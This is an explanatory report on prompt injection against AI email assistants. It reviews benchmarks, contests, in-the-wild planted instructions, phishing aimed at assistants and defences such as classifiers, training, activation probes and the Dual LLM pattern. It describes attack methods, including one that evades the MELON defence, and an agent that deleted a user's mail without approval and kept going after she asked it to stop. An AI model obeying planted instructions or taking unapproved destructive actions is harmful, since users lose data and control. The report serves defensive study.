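A typical compaction prompt asks for the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. This list leaves out instructions such as "don't act yet", which matter more than anything on it. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that reads such a summary and then receives the message "continue" has some reason to think it has permission.

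With the same summaries, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction was not the only cause of the deletions. The summary may still have described the job as deleting mail, which would have given the agent two conflicting accounts of what its user wanted.

Other researchers have found the same weakness outside email, though they differ on how often it occurs. The summaries tested by Wang and colleagues kept an average of only 17% of such instructions across several kinds of long session. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested frontier agents and found that about a third of the rules were missing after the first compaction and about two thirds after the tenth. In real sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times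 as often as descriptions of what to build.

Where a rule appears also matters. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that compaction did not affect how well assistants obeyed rules in the system prompt, which the software keeps in full. When the user gave the same rules during the conversation, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Yue's instruction came during the conversation, as would nearly any that Priya typed.

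Chen and Wang's team each propose a version of the same remedy, storing the rules separately and adding them back after each compaction. This eliminated violations in Chen's main test, and Wang's version preserved over 90% of the instructions. The remedy is inexpensive and doesn't require a new model. However, a model can still break a rule that is in its context, as the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder show.

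Compaction also doesn't explain why OpenClaw ignored Yue's later messages, which were new. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but each of her messages contained other words. If the commenters were right, OpenClaw had an emergency stop, but while her mail was disappearing, Yue didn't know the exact wording it required.

Mail moved to the trash can often be recovered for a while, but a message sent to the wrong person or with the wrong price is much harder to take back. Engadget warns that an assistant that sends mail without review can invent a fact or misunderstand a request, and that the recipient may notice the mistake before the user does.

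### What Priya would notice

| Harm | What Priya would see | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False summary | A normal summary with a wrong figure, or a warning that seems to come from the assistant | Opening the email and comparing it with the summary |
| Phishing let through | An ordinary business message | Phoning the supplier on a number she already has |
| Legitimate mail blocked | Nothing | The supplier asking why she hasn't replied |
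| False memory | Usually nothing, then a confident wrong answer in a later session | Reading the assistant's saved notes, or asking what it has just done |
| Lost instruction | Missing mail, or messages about actions she didn't approve | The activity log, or the trash folder |

Priya would have the best chance of noticing the deletions if she were watching, but Yue noticed hers at once and still couldn't stop them from her phone. Priya could catch a false summary by opening the email, but people use summaries to avoid doing that. It is worth opening the original every time for a payment or a contract.

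The false memory would be the hardest to trace. An email from July could lead the assistant to give her the wrong bank details for the supplier in October. Even if she spots the error, nothing in the answer connects it to that email, and correcting the answer would leave the false note in memory for the next session.

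## How often do attacks succeed, and are criminals using them?

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far to show that they were possible. Before deciding how much to spend on protection, Priya's company would want to know how often such attacks work and whether criminals are trying them.

Some researchers test assistants with a fixed set of attacks. Others run contests in which people keep changing their attacks until one works. A few organisations search real web pages and mail for planted instructions.

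| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with fixed attacks | Which models and defences do better against the same attacks | How they would do against someone who changes an attack after it fails |
| Contests with adaptive attackers | Whether determined people can beat a defence, and how many tries they need | How many real attackers would make the effort |
| Observation of real pages and mail | What people are already planting, and where | Whether any assistant obeyed, or anyone lost data or money |

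Averaging these results into a single rate would be meaningless. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* and found that even the experiments are hard to compare. Researchers measure success in different ways, and few test defences against attackers who adapt to them.

### AgentDojo's simulated office

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used fixed test with four simulated settings for agents, including an office with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The office has 24 tools and 40 user tasks, such as counting the appointments on a given day and summarising them. It also has six attacker goals, such as emailing the user's security code to an outsider.

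The researchers paired every office task with every attacker goal, which gives 240 of the test's 629 cases. In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere an outsider could realistically write, such as the body of an email, and the agent comes across it while working on the user's task.

An ordinary program then compares the simulated office before and after the run. If the attacker wanted a security code, for instance, the program checks whether the agent sent it. The researchers did not use a language model for scoring because planted text that fools the agent might also fool the model judging it.

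AgentDojo reports the attack success rate alongside two measures of utility: the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and the share it completes correctly under attack without doing anything the attacker wanted. The utility measures are needed because an agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero.

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. The main attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, which completed the most tasks of the models studied in depth, when the planted text correctly named the user and the model. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of under 25% against the best agents, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they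 attempted it.

Debenedetti and colleagues wanted others to add new attacks to their test, because a defence that stops a known attack may fail against a slightly different one. The test has since grown to over 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). But many published scores still come from a few familiar attack templates, and recent models do very well against those. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on tests of agents.

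A rate that low could mean that GPT-5 resists planted instructions in general, or only the kind used in these tests. Attacks written by people trying to win a contest help show which explanation is right.

### LLMail-Inject, a contest against an email assistant

Abdelnabi and her colleagues, many of them at Microsoft, ran a public contest in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant. A participant wrote one email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or asked it a question. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address without the user requesting it.

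To win, an email had to be retrieved by the assistant's search, get past the defences, and make the model call the send function with the right address and text. The email was always among the messages the assistant read at the first two levels, but at the other two it had to compete with other mail for a place in the context. The fourth level was closest to a real theft, because the attacker also had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

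The organisers ran the four levels on two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each with five defences, making 40 challenges. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and the second, with stronger defences, ran for five weeks from March 2025. Altogether, 839 people made 461,640 submissions.

Less than 1% of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the first phase succeeded. The defences missed about 180,000 submissions, but only 7,200 of these made the model call the send function, and 3,000 got both the address and the content right.

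The defences caught a further 183,000 emails. About 19% of these made the model call the send function, compared with 4% of the emails that got through. Wording an email mildly enough to escape detection apparently also makes it less effective at manipulating the model. One email that worked reads like a note from a stressed colleague who offers pizza and beer in return for a favour.

The results are different when counted by team. The table shows them for GPT-4o-mini at the level where attackers had to steal the forecast, except in the last column, which covers all levels of the first phase and includes only teams that eventually won.

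| Defence | How it works | Teams that beat it | Average tries before first win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A Microsoft product looks for planted instructions | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | Software marks the outside text and tells the model not to obey it | 53% | Not given |
| TaskTracker | A detector checks the model's internal activity for signs that its task has changed | 44% | 159 |
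| Judge | A language model decides whether an email is an attack | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | An email must get past every defence | 17% | Not given |

The judge was the most effective individual defence, and combining all the defences worked better still. In the second phase, no submission beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. That result is encouraging, but the organisers had updated the classifier, rewritten the judge's instructions and blocked close copies of earlier attacks at the same time, so nobody can say which change made the difference. The contest also lasted only five weeks, so it is limited evidence about what an attacker could do with more time.

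In some ways the contest was easier than a real attack. Participants knew which defences they faced, learned which stages each email had passed, and lost nothing when one failed. Priya's rival would rarely get that much feedback. But participants could not see the assistant's answers and did not know the exact name of the send function, which a real attacker might learn by opening his own account with the same product.

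### The same attacks on newer models

The models used in the contest are now old, so the researchers replayed the contest's attacks on other models. They counted an attack as successful if the model made an unauthorised tool call.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign, 70B | 32% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning effort | 22.8% |

None of these attacks was written specifically for any of the four models. They succeeded against GPT-5 22.8% of the time, more than a hundred times the rate on the fixed tests, so much of its apparent immunity on those tests must be due to which attacks they use. SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection, shows a similar gap. Attacks on it succeed less than 5% of the time in AgentDojo.

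The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 to write 500 new attacks based on techniques that had worked in the contest. Ninety of them (18%) succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) against GPT-5.2. The researchers didn't revise the attacks that failed, so these rates are a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. A model trained to write attacks can do much better, as MemGhost did with emails that planted false memories.

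These figures suggest that newer models resist planted instructions better than older ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't claim to know why, because the models differ in so many ways. The figures don't include a success rate for attacks on Priya's assistant. That rate would depend on the product's filters, the tools the assistant can use and the attacker's effort.

### Why a low rate can still be unsafe

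An attacker can send more than one email. Suppose each planted email has a probability *p* of succeeding, and one email's success or failure has no effect on the next. The chance that a single email fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of *k* emails fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. He would need 69 emails to have an even chance.

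| Success rate per email | 10 emails | 100 emails | 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

The top row uses GPT-5's highest rate on the fixed tests. Even at that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would probably succeed.

Repeated attempts are only approximately independent, however. If an assistant ignores a planted instruction once, it will often ignore an identical copy, so sending the same email 100 times may achieve little more than sending it once. In an extreme case, one of 100 assistants always obeys a certain email and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who sends 100 copies to a single assistant chosen at random still has only a 1% chance of success. If he sends one copy to each of the 100 assistants, he is certain to succeed against one of them.

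An attacker can succeed more often than the formula predicts if he learns from his failures, or less often if the company notices the first few attempts and blocks the sender.

The contest results did not fit the formula well. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the number of tries before a win would vary with a standard deviation about as large as its average. For the text classifier, the average was 89 and the standard deviation was 426. Some teams won almost immediately while others needed hundreds or thousands of tries, so skill and the choice of challenge evidently mattered a good deal.

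Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the few that still work. The contest partly supports him. The researchers later ran the judge on first-phase emails that had made a model call the send function, and it caught 99.4% of them. But about a third of the teams that tried to steal the forecast from GPT-4o-mini had beaten the judge. Those teams had worked on fooling it, which most of the replayed emails were not written to do.

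Filters still offer some protection. Teams that got past the judge needed an average of 506 tries, compared with 89 for the classifier, and a real attacker who sent a company 500 strange emails would risk being noticed. A filter can also stop most of the attacks that criminals send out in bulk without studying each target. It offers much less protection to a company with something valuable enough to justify hundreds of tries.

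The number of attempts also matters when a developer publishes an injection success rate in a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks. A 1% success rate per attempt is a much higher risk than a 1% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, which would mean that about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds if the attempts are independent. A buyer should also check whether the developer tested the bare model or the finished product with its filters on, and whether the attackers were outsiders who could adapt their attacks.

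### What people have planted on the web

Contests show what attackers could do, but not whether anyone outside research is doing it. The largest searches for planted instructions cover web pages, because anyone can read those. Email is private, so only mail providers, security companies and recipients can search it for attacks.

Google researchers looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of two to three billion web pages each month. They searched for typical phrases, had Gemini sort the matches, and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

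The genuine cases included pranks, requests to summarise a page in a certain way, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. Only a few tried to steal data, and those were crude. One appeared to be a website owner's experiment. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to increase in number and sophistication. But it gives no count for the category, so the total could still be very small.

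In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive, some 1.2 billion addresses, for nearly 4,000 phrases. After removing false matches through grouping and manual checks, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one host in 87,000.

Most of the people who planted these instructions weren't trying to steal from anyone. About 81% of the instructions came from the site's own operator. Many were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content or to reveal that a visitor was a bot. The most common template told the model to return random numbers, which would disrupt a program that copies web pages but wouldn't give anyone access to a mailbox.

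The researchers then tested the instructions by asking 13 models, in 5,200 trials, to summarise pages that contained them. Smaller models reading plain text followed the instructions most often, in up to 8% of trials. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its original structure, which may help a model distinguish the main text from hidden notes.

Both searches relied on the same archive and on lists of typical phrases, so they confirm each other less strongly than they seem to. Neither would reliably find instructions written in ordinary business language, like those in the EchoLeak email. They probably undercount the most careful attackers, who have the most reason to avoid familiar phrases.

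### Phishing emails written for two readers

The clearest evidence of real attempts by email comes from Barracuda, an email security company. On 7 October 2026 it published an analysis of phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Infosecurity Magazine describes one that looked like internal correspondence because the sender and recipient were the same mailbox. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation.

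The email had a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open, with the password in the message. Barracuda says this combination makes it harder for ordinary security software to inspect the file. The email also contained hidden text, aimed at AI assistants, that could make a summary describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had sensibly ignored the email might then return to it because of the summary.

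Barracuda also describes an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false priority task for changing a supplier's payment details. If Priya's assistant obeyed, the task could appear in her morning summary next to her real work. Gibney showed something similar in his Outlook test, but Barracuda presents this email as a real-world example.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The accounts describe what the instructions were meant to do, but they do not report that an assistant followed them or that a company paid the wrong person. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) notes that hidden text reaches the model only if the email tool passes it on, so some of these emails may have had no effect on the assistants that processed them.

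Counting emails with hidden text would not show how often criminals use prompt injection, because they also hide text for other reasons. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes another Barracuda finding, that attackers hid harmless text in more than a million phishing emails to make them look innocent to security filters, some of which use AI. The hidden text did not tell an assistant to do anything, so these emails were not prompt injections.

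### Demonstrations and confirmed losses

*The Promptware Kill Chain* collects 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and compares the attacks to malware that works in stages. An attacker gets text into the model's context, overcomes the model's refusals and has it explore what it can reach. The attacker may then make the instructions persist, control them remotely and spread them to other systems before doing the intended harm.

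The attacks from 2023 used two or three of these stages, while several from 2025 and early 2026 used five. At least 21 attacks had four or more stages, according to the paper's abstract and table, though its introduction gives 15. Email is one entry point for six of the 36 attacks, including EchoLeak and ZombieAgent, a January 2026 attack on ChatGPT that could persist in memory and copy itself.

Some of these attacks cost very little to prepare. In one called ForcedLeak, a Salesforce agent could leak customer data to an expired web domain that Salesforce still trusted. An attacker could buy the domain for $5.

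The list shows that researchers can now build more elaborate attacks, but it can't be used to estimate how often criminals use them, because it covers only prominent cases and most are demonstrations by people who reported the flaw. A longer list may partly reflect more researchers looking for flaws and more products to test.

The paper cites a case from November 2024 as the first real financial impact. Someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency by typing messages to it directly, so this was not an attack through planted text. Freysa was also a public game that invited players to talk the agent out of its prize money, which makes it a poor example of crime.

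In May 2026, Darktrace reported only a handful of known victims of prompt injection (*Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, 2026). Darktrace sells email security and would gain from a more alarming figure, so its statement carries some weight. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks by August. This suggests that attempts will become more common, but it is not evidence of losses.

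A low number of known victims is less reassuring here than it would be for ordinary theft. In the eBay experiment, nearly all the successful attacks left no visible sign in the assistant's answer. If Priya's rival learned her price limit this way, she would probably blame the bad deal on his negotiating skill, and nobody would report a crime.

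## Can models and filters learn to ignore planted instructions?

The simplest protection for Priya would be an assistant that could read a stranger's email without obeying instructions in it. Developers have tried to build one by marking outside text, training the model, filtering incoming content and monitoring the model's internal activity. All of these methods can make attacks fail more often. But researchers who keep changing their attacks have beaten most of the versions they have seriously tried to break, so it is more useful to judge each method by how much harder it makes an attack.

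### Marking outside text

Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues described in 2024, puts special tokens throughout any outside text and tells the model not to trust instructions between them. An older method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. If Priya asks for a summary of her supplier's email, the software adds her request again after the email, so that the model reads the request last.

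Both methods need few resources and work with almost any model. But they rely on the model to do as the prompt asks, and in the eBay experiment markers made no difference by themselves. Repeating the user's task also doesn't help much if the attacker presents his goal as a step needed to complete that task.

### Training the model to rank its sources

A developer can instead train the model itself to rank instructions by their source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy that Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. The product maker's instructions rank highest, then the user's, then text from tools. If instructions in an email conflict with Priya's request, the model should follow her request.

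SecAlign trains a model through preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to give one answer and less likely to give another. Each training example is a request accompanied by text that contains a planted instruction. The preferred answer does what the user asked, and the other obeys the planted instruction. Meta SecAlign, from 2025, is a version for agents.

This training changes the model itself, which a warning in the prompt can't do, but the model learns only from the attacks its developers thought to include.

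### Filtering incoming mail

A company can also put a classifier in front of the assistant. Most such classifiers are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. The classifier scores each email for signs of an attack, and the software withholds the email from the assistant if the score is too high.

Classifiers often miss planted text that reads like an ordinary business request. They also flag harmless mail, and this matters more than it might seem because attacks are rare. Suppose Priya's company receives 100,000 emails, of which 10 contain attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail will produce:

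- 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 true alarms
- 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. If the software withholds every email the filter flags, the assistant will miss 1,000 harmless ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one harmless email in 10,000.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a filter that flags unusual-looking text. They set it to a 1% false-alarm rate, which they consider high, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that wrongly intervened in 61% to 65% of harmless agent tasks, while attacks still succeeded in 10% to 18% of cases on average. An agent reads several pieces of text during a task, and any of them can set off a false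 alarm.

A correct warning is little use if it comes too late. TechRadar reports that the AI agent Manus warned its owner about a malicious email only after running code hidden in it, a flaw its maker has since fixed.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The most important test of these methods is *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models that need such defences. Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

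The researchers mainly used programs to improve the attacks. In one method, a search, a language model wrote planted texts and the program tried them on the defended agent. Another model scored each text from 1 to 10 for how close it came to working. The program then gave the first model some of the attempts and the agent's responses, and prompted it to write better ones. In a different method, they trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that came closer to success. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

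Two of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model. The other ten concern planted instructions:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on planted instructions | Every case tested |
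| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

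AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting or sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The rate for Meta SecAlign rose to 96% without any change to the defence.

MELON is an example of a defence that is easier to evade if the attacker knows how it works. It runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the outside text probably caused it. An attacker who knew this could plant an instruction that told the model to ignore that instruction when summarising, so the harmful call appeared only in the run with the user's original request.

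These percentages measure how often a long search eventually found an attack that worked in a given scenario, so a 95% rate does not mean that a single email to Priya would succeed 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and for the classifiers, the search program could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. But the human contestants had less information and still beat every challenge. As a group, they succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the search program.

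The result also fits earlier work by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, who bypassed all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50%. Nasr's team still sees some value in classifiers because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. The team also reports that combining several filters did not solve the problem. However, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini's combined defences in the second phase of LLMail-Inject. A search program with detailed feedback is a stronger attacker than most contestants, which may explain the difference.

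### Training Gemini on attacks that worked

If training on a fixed collection of attacks is too narrow, developers can look for new attacks on their own model and train on those. Shi and colleagues describe how Google did this for Gemini 2.5.

The team created many conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private data. Automated attackers then wrote planted texts that made the model leak the data. For each successful attack, the team produced a safe answer that carried out the user's request and ignored the attack. It trained the model on these answers and also used reinforcement learning.

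To test the result, the researchers had the attackers start again on the new model. In each test, the user asked for a summary of an email or a calendar event, and the planted text was meant to make Gemini send out a passport number from earlier in the conversation. The attacker had to write one text that worked across many conversations without seeing them. The table shows the success rate of the best attack each method found.

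| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which writes in ordinary language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic, which also writes in ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search, which adds random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate across the six tests fell from about 89% to 42%. Training nearly eliminated successful attacks that use random-looking text, but an attacker would instead use TAP, which still worked in more than half of the email tests and almost all of the calendar tests. The training examples included the email function but not the calendar one, which may be why TAP remained so effective in the calendar tests. Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

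When Shi and colleagues replayed a set of attacks written for Gemini 2.0 against the new model, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They say they would have overestimated the new model's resistance if they had relied on this fixed test alone.

The training did not noticeably reduce the model's usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard when it launched. The tests covered the model alone, without the extra protections in Google's products, so they don't show how often an attack on the finished assistant would succeed.

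### Showing the model a picture of the email

Models learn to follow instructions mostly from written examples, while images appear in their training mainly as things to describe. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, use this difference as a defence. Their software turns all outside text into a picture of black letters on a white background before the model sees it. Priya's own request stays as text. The model can read the email in the picture but is less likely to obey instructions in it.

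When the researchers gave six models two conflicting harmless instructions, one as text and one in an image, the models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the image. The defence also reduced the success of fixed attacks on AgentDojo for nine of ten models. The exception, Claude Opus 4.7, was already at zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 83.1% to 41.5%.

The team then tested stronger attacks from two automated methods and from seven experts who worked a total of 144 hours. The attackers were not supposed to know about the pictures in advance, but the automated methods could use the defended agent's responses to refine their attacks. The team collected all the attacks that worked on any model and tried them on six models doing simulated banking tasks. A scenario counted as a success for the attacker if any of these attacks worked.

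| Model | Outside content as text | Outside content as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

The defence made a large difference for Claude Haiku 4.5, almost none for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and little for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The percentages for the last two models are consistent with a test of 42 scenarios. If so, the picture prevented just one successful attack on each.

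The low rates for those two models without the defence are encouraging, because this was a much harder test than a fixed set of attacks. The rates may still understate the models' vulnerability, because each attack method targeted only four models directly, so some of the six faced attacks developed on other models.

The effect on ordinary work varies. In customer-service tasks, three models lost only one or two percentage points. In programming tasks, two of the three lost 9 or 10 points, since one misread character can ruin an edit. On AgentDojo, changes in the share of tasks completed under attack ranged from a 14.4-point loss to a 9.7-point gain. Priya would have reason to worry about account numbers and part codes, where the assistant could misread a digit and confidently give a wrong answer. The pictures also cost more to process, though the total bill at most doubled in the researchers'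 measurements.

The defence can't help with a scanned attachment, because any instruction in it is already part of an image. It may also weaken as models change. After the researchers trained three models on harmless instructions written in images, attacks delivered as images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Developers may end up giving similar training to agents meant to operate a computer by looking at its screen.

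### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. An activation detector looks for patterns in these numbers that suggest the model has read a planted instruction. TaskTracker, one of the defences in LLMail-Inject, compares the model's hidden states before and after it reads outside text. Most earlier work on activation detectors covered single exchanges with a chatbot, not agents that take many steps.

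In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on eight open models working as agents. Their detector was a simple linear probe, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results. They trained it on some attacks, tasks and system prompts and tested it on others.

Given one moment when the agent had just read a planted instruction and one when it hadn't, the probe scored the first higher 93% to 98% of the time. The signal was there even when the model went on to obey the attacker, so these models' internal activity contains information about the attack that does not reliably affect what they do.

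When the probe's score passes a threshold, the researchers' software begins the model's reasoning with a short passage about the risk of planted instructions. The table compares this defence with a simpler one, which adds a safety reminder to every tool result. The last two columns show the share of harmless tasks the agent completed.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, reminder | Attack success, probe | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, probe |
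|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

The probe clearly helped Qwen3-8B, but on the two largest models tested, the reminder did almost as well. These results are also for fixed attacks. The researchers tested the probe against two kinds of adaptive attack, and it detected both very well. One rewrote the planted text until it fooled the agent, and the other asked the model not to represent the attack internally. An attacker who knew about the probe would try to keep adjusting the text to lower the probe's score, and neither attack did this.

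Base rates matter here too. In the test data for one of the models, about a quarter of the moments came after a planted instruction, but far fewer would in Priya's inbox. Her company therefore can't use the 93% to 98% figure to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

A company that uses a closed model through its maker's service can't see the model's hidden states. It might be able to run a small open model alongside and monitor that model's hidden states instead. The Qwen3-8B probe worked about as well on records of other models' tasks as those models' own probes did.

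### Checking what caused an action

A program can also wait until the assistant is about to act and then check whether outside text caused the action. AgentSentry does this without access to the model's internals. Suppose Priya asks her assistant to arrange a lunch, and after reading an invitation it is about to forward her mail to a stranger. AgentSentry would check whether the invitation caused it to try to forward the mail.

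AgentSentry pauses before the mail goes out and reruns the decision without taking any action. In one rerun, it replaces Priya's request with a request that the model quote any outside text meant to control the assistant. It then removes the quoted passages from the invitation and reruns the decision with Priya's original request. If the assistant no longer tries to forward her mail, the removed text was probably the cause. AgentSentry then continues from the cleaned invitation, so Priya still gets her lunch appointment.

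Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, which are all fairly old. Without a defence, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded on average 26%, 39% and 33% of the time. With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 78% to 76% on GPT-4o and from 86% to 80% on Qwen3-Max, but rose from 72% to 75% on GPT-3.5-turbo. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. It also increased the average time for a harmless task on Qwen3-Max from 17 to 38 seconds.

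The team also designed 36 attacks to target AgentSentry's mechanisms. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those got past AgentSentry. Both supplied a false recipient as if it were an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction to remove. Priya's rival could do the same by giving his own address as the supplier's new one. In a separate test with longer tasks, where the planted text took effect later or arrived in pieces, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

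MELON's record is a reason for caution about the zero result. In the same fixed tests, attacks on MELON succeeded between 1% and 2% of the time on average, yet Nasr's search program beat it in up to 95% of scenarios. Nineteen working attacks are a useful start, but a much weaker test than a program that keeps improving its attacks.

### What the attacker has to spend

Defences give attackers more work. Shi's team could develop a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10, while expert testing of the picture defence cost about $20,000. The $20,000 covered work on several models, with and without the defence, so it isn't the price of one successful attack.

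Combining training with a warning can also help. TAP succeeded in 94.6% of the calendar tests on the trained Gemini 2.5, but in 6.2% when the researchers also placed a warning after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information. Most of that protection probably came from the warning, since the rate for Gemini 2.0 with the same warning was 10.8%. The warning can get in the way when Priya wants her assistant to send private information to someone she trusts. Shi and colleagues also suspect it would work less well against multi-step attacks.

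These methods make successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out. But testers can't try every possible email, so no test result can guarantee that the next attack will fail.

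## What can be guaranteed by keeping untrusted text away from decisions?

Developers can assume that some email will eventually fool the model, and limit what happens next. Ordinary software enforces these limits without interpreting the email, so an attacker can't get past them with better wording. The resulting guarantees are firmer than a low attack success rate, but they cover less than they first seem to, and an assistant built this way usually completes fewer tasks.

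### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model takes Priya's requests and can use tools, but it never receives the text of an email. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose Priya asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the result as $VAR2, and signals to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. When the privileged model sends a command to display $VAR2, the controller shows Priya the summary.

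If the email contains an instruction to forward Priya's whole mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it cannot send mail. The privileged model, which can send mail, receives only Priya's request and the names of the variables.

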